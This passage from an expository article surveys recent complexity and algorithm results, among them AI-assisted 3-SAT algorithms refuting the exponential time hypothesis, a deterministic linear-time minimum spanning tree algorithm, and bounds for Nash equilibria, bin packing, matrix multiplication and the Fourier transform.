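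2^O(*m*/√log *m*).

This isn't good enough when a formula has far more clauses than variables. An older technique called *sparsification* first splits such a formula into many formulas with fewer clauses. No assignment satisfies two of them, so the algorithm can add up their counts of satisfying assignments. This gives a time bound of 2^O(*n* log log *n*/√log *n*). *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the same bound for OpenAI's algorithm, and both results cover clauses of any fixed length. The bound rules out the exponential time hypothesis, so lower bounds that assumed it are no longer supported.

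### Inputs larger than the universe

The exponent contains a factor of log log *n*/√log *n*, which falls very slowly as *n* grows. The table shows what its value would be if the constant hidden in the O were 1.

| Number of variables | log log *n*/√log *n* |
|---|---|
| 2²⁰, about a million | 0.97 |
| 2⁶⁴ | 0.75 |
| 2²⁵⁶ | 0.50 |
| 2¹⁰²⁴ | 0.31 |
| 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ | 0.06 |

The older algorithms have 0.39 in the same place, so the new bound would beat them only above 2⁵⁰⁰ variables, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 2²⁶⁶). The real constants are worse, and Majdoddin calculated the number of variables above which each bound beats the best older algorithms.

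| Algorithm | Kind of formula | Size at which the bound starts to win |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, as published | as many clauses as variables | 2^33,858 clauses |
| Anthropic, with Majdoddin's improvements | as many clauses as variables | 2^420 clauses |
| OpenAI, version in an appendix | as many clauses as variables | about 2^(4.4 × 10¹⁰) clauses |
| Anthropic, as published | any | about 2^(2.2 × 10¹²) variables |
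| Anthropic, with Majdoddin's improvements | any | about 2^(8.6 × 10⁹) variables |
| OpenAI, main version | any | at least 2^(1.09 × 10¹⁰) variables |

These figures use only the main term of each bound, so the true sizes may be larger. Majdoddin wrote the paper with Claude models, but two other researchers have confirmed parts of it. Tulsyan independently arrived at 2^33,858, and Majdoddin's model exactly reproduces a figure that Szeider calculated for formulas with five times as many clauses as variables.

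Majdoddin also proved that better constants can't close the gap. Anthropic's algorithm arranges its groups in a grid at each level, and no algorithm of this type can gain on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. The proof doesn't cover OpenAI's algorithm, which works differently but is no more practical. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider worked out from the algorithm's parameters that both versions try every assignment on any input that fits in a computer's memory. The faster part starts only above 2^131,071 variables or clauses.

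Neither company meant its algorithm to be run, as both papers state. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of it will ever beat clause learning, the method behind Kissat and most other practical SAT solvers. The algorithm with the best proved bound for 3-SAT is useless in practice. Clause learning has much weaker bounds, but solvers built on it, such as SATLUTION's, handle most competition problems.

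The new algorithm also does not lead to faster algorithms for many other hard problems. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow gives the example of the travelling salesman problem, whose best exact algorithm still takes roughly 2ⁿ steps. Translating it into 3-SAT requires so many variables that the speedup disappears.

### Checking the 3-SAT proofs

OpenAI published a Lean proof with its paper. It proves a slightly weaker bound than the one in the text, but that bound is enough to refute the hypothesis. A proof checker cannot verify that a Lean statement expresses the intended result. Szeider read the statement and found that it does.

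Anthropic's Lean proof includes a Turing machine, a formal model of a computer, so it covers the calculation itself, which Lehre's proofs about random search left out. Proofs of this kind take extra work because Lean requires steps that people consider too obvious to write down. Fortnow's *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of a program that combines some strings bit by bit, runs a fast test on each result and reports whether any test succeeded. Any computer scientist can see that this program runs in polynomial time, but proving it about a Turing machine in Lean is very complicated.

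People have also worked through the argument. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, accepting a somewhat slower algorithm to make the idea clearer. In November Mazor and Pass published what they call an elementary refutation, which *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) cites alongside the two original papers. OpenAI also arranged for Impagliazzo and Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, and Ryan Williams to verify and study its proof.

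### Minimum spanning trees in linear time

A *minimum spanning tree* is the cheapest set of links that connects all the nodes of a network. If each pair of three towns could be joined by a road, and the roads cost 1, 2 and 3, the tree consists of the roads costing 1 and 2. One can drop the most expensive link on any closed loop, because the rest of the loop still connects the same nodes.

An algorithm for this problem has to read the cost of every link, so it can't take less than linear time, a constant times the number of links *m*. In the 1990s Karger, Klein and Tarjan reached linear time with an algorithm that tosses coins:

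1. Three times in a row, select the cheapest link at every node and merge the nodes that these links join. Each round at least halves the number of nodes, so at most *n*/8 remain.
2. Toss a coin for each remaining link, and use the same algorithm to find the cheapest tree among the links that come up heads.
3. Discard every link that would be the most expensive on the loop it forms with that tree. On average, at most *n*/4 links remain.
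4. Use the same algorithm on what is left.

If the work outside the two recursive calls takes *c*(*m* + *n*) steps, the expected time T satisfies

T(*m*, *n*) ≤ T(*m*/2, *n*/8) + T(*n*/4, *n*/8) + *c*(*m* + *n*).

The bound 2*c*(*m* + *n*) works because, under it, the two calls together take at most 2*c*(*m*/2 + *n*/2) = *c*(*m* + *n*) steps. The bound holds for every network, but only on average over the coin tosses.

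Nobody knew whether an algorithm that makes no random choices and only compares costs could also run in linear time. *Linear-Time Pointer-Machine Algorithms for Path-Evaluation Problems on Trees and Graphs* lists the nearest results. Fredman and Willard's algorithm runs in linear time, but it treats the costs as strings of bits instead of only comparing them. Chazelle's algorithm only compares costs and takes *m* × α steps, where α is the inverse of the Ackermann function. The Ackermann function grows so fast that α is at most 4 for any network that could ever exist. Pettie and Ramachandran proved that their algorithm is as fast as possible, up to a constant factor, but they did not know how fast that is.

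On November 23, 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. Their algorithm only compares edge weights. Pettie and Ramachandran's algorithm is as fast as any algorithm of that kind, so it must also run in linear time.

The practical gain is probably small or nonexistent. The new bound removes a factor of at most 4, and a larger constant in the new algorithm could easily cancel that. The result matters because it closes the gap between the algorithm and the obvious lower limit on a problem that had been open for decades. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had spent about two years on the problem, according to her husband in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026).

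Aaronson also quotes the paper's statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". By the same account, the three researchers carefully verified the proof, then simplified and clarified it. In the LegoNE experiments, by contrast, people had supplied the mathematical ideas.

The same month, *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026) gave results on a related problem, finding the shortest routes from one node to all the others. Gemini and GPT models helped write the paper, and its Lean files are public.

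### Proofs that are correct but hard to understand

A Lean certificate lets people trust a theorem before anyone understands its proof. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Shtetl-Optimized* on October 7, the day after OpenAI's large release, that apparently almost no human had understood any of the proofs. One of them is a proof of the unique games conjecture, which concerns the limits of approximation algorithms. Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture for most of her career. The proof came with a Lean certificate, but she found the paper so badly written that it was "impossible to read it without AI help". Many of its citations were irrelevant, and it used earlier work without explaining why known obstacles didn't apply. She got a clear statement of one central step only by asking OpenAI's Astra model to piece it together from claims scattered through the paper.

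A reader can also check every line of a proof without understanding it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls that as a student in 1985 he spent many hours verifying every step of a difficult handwritten proof. When he began to present it, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition instead, and he had none. He understood the result only years later, when he helped write a different proof. He also notes that people's first drafts are often unclear, and that a reader who gets stuck can now ask a model for help.

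The 3-SAT result shows how quickly this can happen when many people are interested. O'Donnell's simplified proof appeared within days of the announcement. Less than four weeks after the announcement, Siggy (2026), a blogger with a physics doctorate, published a rough outline for general readers, *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis*. Majdoddin's limit of 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables also depended on understanding the algorithm, because it required a description of what all grid algorithms have in common. The Lean proof certifies one running time for one algorithm and does not show whether a better version is possible.

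## How close the proved bounds are to the best possible

A guarantee such as 0.30954 may not be tight, either because the algorithm never does that badly or because a different algorithm could do better. A single input on which the algorithm does that badly rules out the first possibility, but ruling out the second takes a theorem about every possible algorithm.

### Games on which equilibrium algorithms do their worst

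Chen, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *On Tightness of Tsaknakis-Spirakis Descent Methods for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, built games on which the algorithm with the guarantee of 0.3393 does exactly that badly. A later version of the paper adds games for the 1/3 algorithm. In one of these, each player has three options (the row player's payoff comes first):

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0, 0 | 0, 1/3 | 0, 1/3 |
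| **2** | 1/3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **3** | 1/3, 0 | 1/2, 1 | 1/2, 1 |

This game is easy for a person to solve, since both players earn 1, the highest possible payoff, if both choose option 2. But the algorithm first adjusts both strategies in small steps until no small change lowers the larger of the two players' regrets, and this stage can end with both playing option 1. Each player then earns 0 but could earn 1/3 by switching alone.

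To see why it stops there, suppose both players move a probability *s* from option 1 to option 2. Option 2 then earns (1 − *s*)/3 + *s*, and each player's regret is

(1 − *s*)(1 + 2*s*)/3.

The regret is 1/3 at *s* = 0, rises to 3/8 at *s* = 1/4 and falls below 1/3 only after *s* = 1/2. Small steps therefore increase the regret, although a large one leads to an exact equilibrium.

The algorithm's second phase tries to improve on the stopping point by using each player's best reply to it. Options 2 and 3 are equally good replies to option 1. If the algorithm gets option 3 for both players, it returns the pair it started from, which has a regret of 1/3. No mix of options 1 and 3 has a lower regret.

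So no proof can lower the 1/3 for this algorithm. Li and Li's algorithm, started from the same stopping point, solves the game exactly. One of its SimpleMixing calls keeps the column player on option 3 and looks for the best row strategy to pair with it, which is option 2. Both players then earn 1.

If the strategies at the stopping point are fixed, the conditions for a worst case are linear in the payoffs, so a linear program can generate many such games. Chen and colleagues used these games to test how often the 0.3393 algorithm reaches its worst case. From random starting strategies, it almost never ended at the worst-case point, even in games built to have one. In large games, slightly changing the strategies and restarting usually led to a much better pair. Fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly gives the best reply to the opponent's past choices, has a guarantee of only about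 0.5, but it typically reached a regret of about 0.001 on these games. A 2016 algorithm with a different design ended at a regret of 0.3393 every time.

Li and Li verified with exact arithmetic that all the inequalities in their proof can hold at 0.30954, so those inequalities can't yield a lower figure. But there may be no game that produces the few numbers in that solution, and Li and Li don't give a worst-case game for their algorithm. Jaillet and Farina's 0.2929 for symmetric games is also a proved upper limit, which the algorithm may not reach.

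### Bad inputs from a program search

Program search can also look for inputs on which an algorithm does badly. In *The Art of Being Difficult*, Nikoleit, Anand and colleagues (2026) had FunSearch write programs that generate an input for a standard heuristic, and scored each program by how badly the heuristic did on that input. People then simplified the best programs and tried to prove general results about them.

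One target was best fit when an adversary chooses the item sizes but the items arrive in random order. In that setting, 1.7 is still an upper bound on the ratio, and the highest proved lower bound had been 1.3.

FunSearch found 14 items on which best fit needs about 1.497 times the optimal number of bins on average. Five of the items each fill 0.08 of a bin, seven each fill 0.114, one fills 0.2 and one fills 0.6. The researchers simplified this to six items of size 1/6 and seven of size 1/7.

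The optimal packing of six items of size 1/6 and seven of size 1/7 uses two bins, one for each size. A bin with an item of size 1/6 can hold at most six items, since six items of 1/7 and one of 1/6 add up to slightly more than 1. Best fit puts the first six items into one bin. If these include both sizes, the next six go into a second bin and the last item needs a third. Best fit uses only two bins when the first six items are all the same size, which happens in 8 of the 1,716 possible orders of the two sizes. Averaged over all orders, it uses 2.995 bins, or 1.498 times the optimum. With *m* items of size 1/*m* and *m* + 1 items of size 1/(*m* + 1), orders that need only two bins become rarer as *m* grows, and the ratio approaches 1.5.

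A plain local search, which adjusted thirteen item sizes directly for three minutes per run, reached 1.478. Its sizes (0.003, 0.005, 0.006 and so on) show no pattern that anyone could extend. FunSearch produced a program with repeated values, which people could generalize.

| Heuristic | Earlier lower limit | FunSearch alone | After refinement by people | Proved upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
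| Best fit, random order | 1.3 | 1.497 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Nemhauser–Ullmann algorithm for knapsack problems | 2 | 647 | grows faster than any power of *n* | exponential |
| Hierarchical clustering (*k*-median) | 1 | 1.538 | 1.618 | 16 |
| Iterative rounding for the gasoline problem | 2 | 3.05 | 4.65 | none |

In the knapsack problem, the goal is to pack items with a high total profit and a low total weight. The Nemhauser–Ullmann algorithm adds the items one by one and keeps a list of the best trade-offs. Its running time would be reasonable if no intermediate list were much longer than the final one, but on the new inputs some intermediate lists are much longer. In the gasoline problem, the goal is to place fuel cans along a circular road so that a small tank is enough to drive round it. The new inputs refute a conjecture that the heuristic's answer is never more than twice the optimum.

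The clustering result is a limit on any algorithm, however long it runs. It concerns nested groupings, in which each coarser grouping merges groups of the finer one. For some data, every nested family includes a grouping whose objective value is at least 1.618 times that of the best grouping with the same number of groups.

### What no online packing rule can do

The lower limit of 1.5 for every online bin-packing rule was proved using lists that fit into two bins. For long lists, researchers use the *asymptotic* ratio, which ignores any fixed number of extra bins.

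If *N* items of size 4 arrive and bins have capacity 10, a rule can put two items into each of *d* bins and one into each of the others. This uses *N* − *d* bins, while the optimum is *N*/2. If *N* items of size 6 follow, each needs its own bin or a bin with a single 4, so the rule ends with *N* + *d* bins, while the optimum is *N*. With *p* = *d*/*N*, the two ratios are 2 − 2*p* and 1 + *p*. The adversary can stop after the 4s or continue, so the rule has to keep both ratios low. The larger one is smallest at *p* = 1/3, where both equal 4/3.

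More batches give higher limits. In 2018 Balogh and colleagues raised the limit to 1.54278 with items that include sizes near 1/49, 1/7, 1/3 and 1/2 of a bin, choosing some later batches according to how the rule packed earlier ones. The same year they published Advanced Harmonic, a rule with a guarantee of 1.57829 that sorts items into about two hundred size classes and combines the classes in fixed proportions. FunSearch's rule for bins of capacity 150 does much worse, with a ratio of at least 2.17 on arbitrarily long lists of items of sizes 20 and 65.

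*Tightening the Online Bin Packing Gap from Both Sides* (Martin, 2026) lowered the upper bound from 1.57829 to 1.57821, which closed 0.2% of the gap between the upper and lower bounds. The proof divides the possible inputs into 402 scenarios. Martin solved each one exactly instead of accepting a good enough bound, then adjusted the proportions. A separately written program rechecked all 402 scenarios.

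The more interesting result explains why the lower limit has stopped rising. In the 2018 construction, the optimal packing wastes no space, wherever the adversary stops. If the adversary adds a batch with a total size of *V* bins, the optimal number of bins therefore grows by at least *V*. An online rule can pack the new items separately, and if it fills those bins to at least 1/1.5428, or about 65%, it needs at most 1.5428*V* of them, so the overall ratio doesn't rise. Items up to half a bin in size always pack this well on their own, and so do items above 65%. Only items between 50% and 65% of a bin don't, because each takes a whole bin. Extra batches can therefore improve the limit only by using items in that range. One such batch, added to a short version of the construction, didn't bring it above the 2018 limit.

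For the upper bound, Advanced Harmonic's worst cases involve bins with two medium-sized items, which no known technique addresses. Martin concludes that both the upper and lower bounds are close to the limits of their methods.

### What no fast algorithm can do for games

A computer with unlimited time can find an exact equilibrium of any two-player game, so limits on algorithms for this problem must concern running time. These limits all rest on unproved assumptions, because proving outright that no polynomial-time algorithm exists would also prove that P is not NP.

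The usual assumption concerns a problem called End-of-Line. It involves a network in which every node has at most one link in and one link out, so the network consists of separate lines and loops. Two small circuits compute the node before and the node after any given one. Given one end of a line, the task is to find another end. One must exist because every line has two, but the network can have exponentially many nodes, and no known algorithm is reliably fast. PPAD is the class of problems that translate into End-of-Line, and finding exact equilibria is as hard as any of them.

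The *exponential time hypothesis for PPAD* states that solving End-of-Line takes about 2ⁿ steps for circuits with a description of length *n*, though the exponent may be smaller than *n* by a factor of any fixed power of log *n*. In 2016 Rubinstein proved that, if this hypothesis holds, there is a constant error ε₀ > 0 such that finding an ε₀-approximate equilibrium of a game with *n* options per player takes roughly *n*^(log *n*) steps, a running time called *quasi-polynomial*. For *n* = 1,000 this is about 10³⁰ steps, compared with 10⁹ for a procedure that takes *n*³ steps.

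An algorithm by Lipton, Markakis and Mehta nearly matches this, taking about *n*^(log *n*/ε²) steps for any error ε. If one draws about log *n*/ε² random samples from each player's equilibrium strategy, an equal mix of each player's samples is usually an ε-approximate equilibrium. The algorithm can therefore search for one without being given an exact equilibrium, by trying every equal mix of that many samples.

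If the hypothesis holds, the time needed for very small constant errors is therefore nearly settled. It is still unknown how small an error a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve. Google's algorithm achieves 1/5. Rubinstein's theorem states that some constant ε₀ exists but doesn't give its value, so it does not rule out a polynomial-time algorithm for an error of 0.1.

For games with more players, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) proved a much stronger limit in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*. Under the PPAD hypothesis, no polynomial-time method can guarantee 0.9, or any other constant below 1, for every number of players. A guarantee of 1 is worthless because no regret exceeds 1. The existing guarantees approach 1 as the number of players grows. The best guarantee for three players is 0.5 + δ, and the standard extension described earlier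 turns it into about 2/3 for four players, 3/4 for five and 4/5 for six.

Their proof turns a hard game G into a game H with many more players:

1. Each player of H submits a list of *t* suggestions. A suggestion names one option for every player of G.
2. In each of *t* rounds, the rules score every suggestion by how well its options would do against the average of all the suggestions in that round. They then cut the weights of low-scoring lists until only a fixed share *q* of the total weight is left.
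3. A player earns 1 if their list never lost any weight, and 0 otherwise.

The average payoff can't exceed *q*ᵗ, which is 1/32 for *q* = 1/2 and *t* = 5. Suppose the average of the suggestions is not close to an equilibrium of G in any round. Then there are always enough poor suggestions to absorb the cut, so a player who had submitted the top suggestion in every round would have kept all their weight and earned nearly 1. The average regret is therefore close to 31/32. So if every regret in H is at most 0.9, the average of the suggestions must be close to an equilibrium of G in at least one round. A fast algorithm with a guarantee of 0.9 for H would then solve the hard game G. The number of players in H depends on the errors involved but not on the size of G. Deng and colleagues used AI tools to find and simplify the proof.

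For some families of games, researchers have found the best guarantee a fast algorithm can give. Deng and colleagues cite games on a network in which each player has two options and interacts only with their neighbours. If everyone tosses a coin, each player's regret is half the difference between two payoffs, so it is at most 1/2. Deligkas and colleagues proved that guaranteeing any constant below 1/2 is as hard as End-of-Line, so no fast algorithm can do it unless every problem in PPAD is easy.

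Another such family is anonymous games, in which payoffs depend on how many others choose each option, as when commuters choose between routes. With *n* players and a fixed number of options, polynomial-time algorithms reach an error of 1/*n*ᵃ for every *a* below 1. *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (Liu, 2026) showed that reaching an error of 1/*n* requires quasi-polynomial time with three options, again under the PPAD hypothesis. The proof translates an End-of-Line problem of length *M* into a game with about *N* = 2^√*M* players. Since *M* = (log *N*)², the assumed 2^*M* steps become *N*^(log *N*).

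### After the exponential time hypothesis

The October 2026 algorithms for 3-SAT, which refuted the original exponential time hypothesis, also speed up End-of-Line. One can write the two circuits of an End-of-Line instance as a 3-SAT formula whose number of variables is proportional to *n* and whose satisfying assignments each describe an end of a line. The new algorithms find a satisfying assignment in 2^O(*n* log log *n*/√log *n*) steps by fixing the variables one at a time and checking whether a solution remains.

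This saves a factor of less than √log *n* in the exponent. The PPAD hypothesis already allows for any fixed power of log *n* there, so the saving doesn't refute it. Deng and colleagues also note that the two results don't directly contradict the hypothesis. Rubinstein's and Liu's bounds remain valid for the same reason. But an algorithm that solved 3-SAT in 2^(*n*^0.99) steps would refute the PPAD hypothesis too.

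Many other limits had assumed the original hypothesis directly. Brunner and colleagues propose basing them on the older *satisfiability hypothesis* of Stearns and Hunt from 1990. It states that for every ε above zero, no algorithm solves all satisfiability problems of length *L* in 2^(*L*^(1−ε)) steps. The new running time is consistent with this because dividing an exponent by √log *n* reduces it by less than dividing it by any positive power of *n* would.

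They also prove that limits on 3-SAT carry over to other problems. If 3-SAT formulas of size *s* can be translated into inputs of size about *sᵇ* for another problem, then no algorithm solves that problem in 2^(*L*^(1/*b* − ε)) steps on inputs of size *L*. For example, translating into planar networks squares the size, so *b* = 2.

| Problem | Ruled out before | Ruled out under the older hypothesis |
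|---|---|---|
| Smallest vertex cover, *n* nodes | 2^o(*n*) steps | 2^(*n*^(1−ε)) steps |
| Round trip through all *n* nodes of a planar network | 2^o(√*n*) | 2^(*n*^(1/2−ε)) |
| Choosing one entry from each row of a *k*-by-*k* table so that all choices are compatible | 2^o(*k* log *k*) | 2^(*k*^(1−ε)) |

The first two limits lose very little. The third loses its logarithm, because the older hypothesis can't detect factors that small.

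Limits that assume only that P is not NP are unaffected, including the 3/2 for bin packing and those from AlphaEvolve's gadgets. Khot and Regev had shown that if the unique games conjecture is true, no efficient algorithm for vertex cover has a constant ratio below 2 unless P = NP. OpenAI proved the conjecture in October, so the standard algorithm's ratio of 2 is the best possible constant if P is not NP.

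### Bounds that meet

The linear-time algorithm for minimum spanning trees matches an obvious lower bound. Two results that OpenAI released on November 24, 2026 are harder to obtain because in both cases the obvious lower bound is too low, and the true one needed a separate proof.

Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes at least about *n*² steps because the answer has *n*² entries, and many researchers expected the best possible exponent to be 2. According to Maier, OpenAI's November paper proves that no method has an exponent below 9/4, which OpenAI had reached in October. So for every ε above zero, some algorithm takes at most about *n*^(2.25+ε) steps, but none takes only *n*^(2.25−ε).

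The theorem also limits the small schemes that AlphaEvolve and others search for. Any scheme for *m*-by-*m* matrices needs at least *m*^2.25 multiplications, because applying a scheme with fewer recursively would give an exponent below 9/4. For 4-by-4 matrices this means at least 23 multiplications, compared with 48 in the best known scheme. The theorem settles the growth rate for large matrices but gives little information about the best scheme for any small size.

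The second result concerns the Fourier transform, which splits a signal of *n* samples into its frequencies. The standard method, the fast Fourier transform, takes a constant times *n* log *n* steps. In October OpenAI found algorithms that take very slightly fewer steps. The November result shows that a *linear circuit* can compute the transform in about *n*√log *n* steps and that, apart from a constant factor, no linear circuit can use fewer (Maier 2026, *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...*). The result has a machine-checked proof in Lean.

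In a linear circuit, each step multiplies two earlier values by fixed numbers and adds the results. The fast Fourier transform is also a linear circuit, so it can be compared fairly with the new circuits. For a million samples, log *n* is about 20 and √log *n* is about 4.5. Whether the new circuits use fewer steps at that size depends on the constant factors, which the theorem does not specify.
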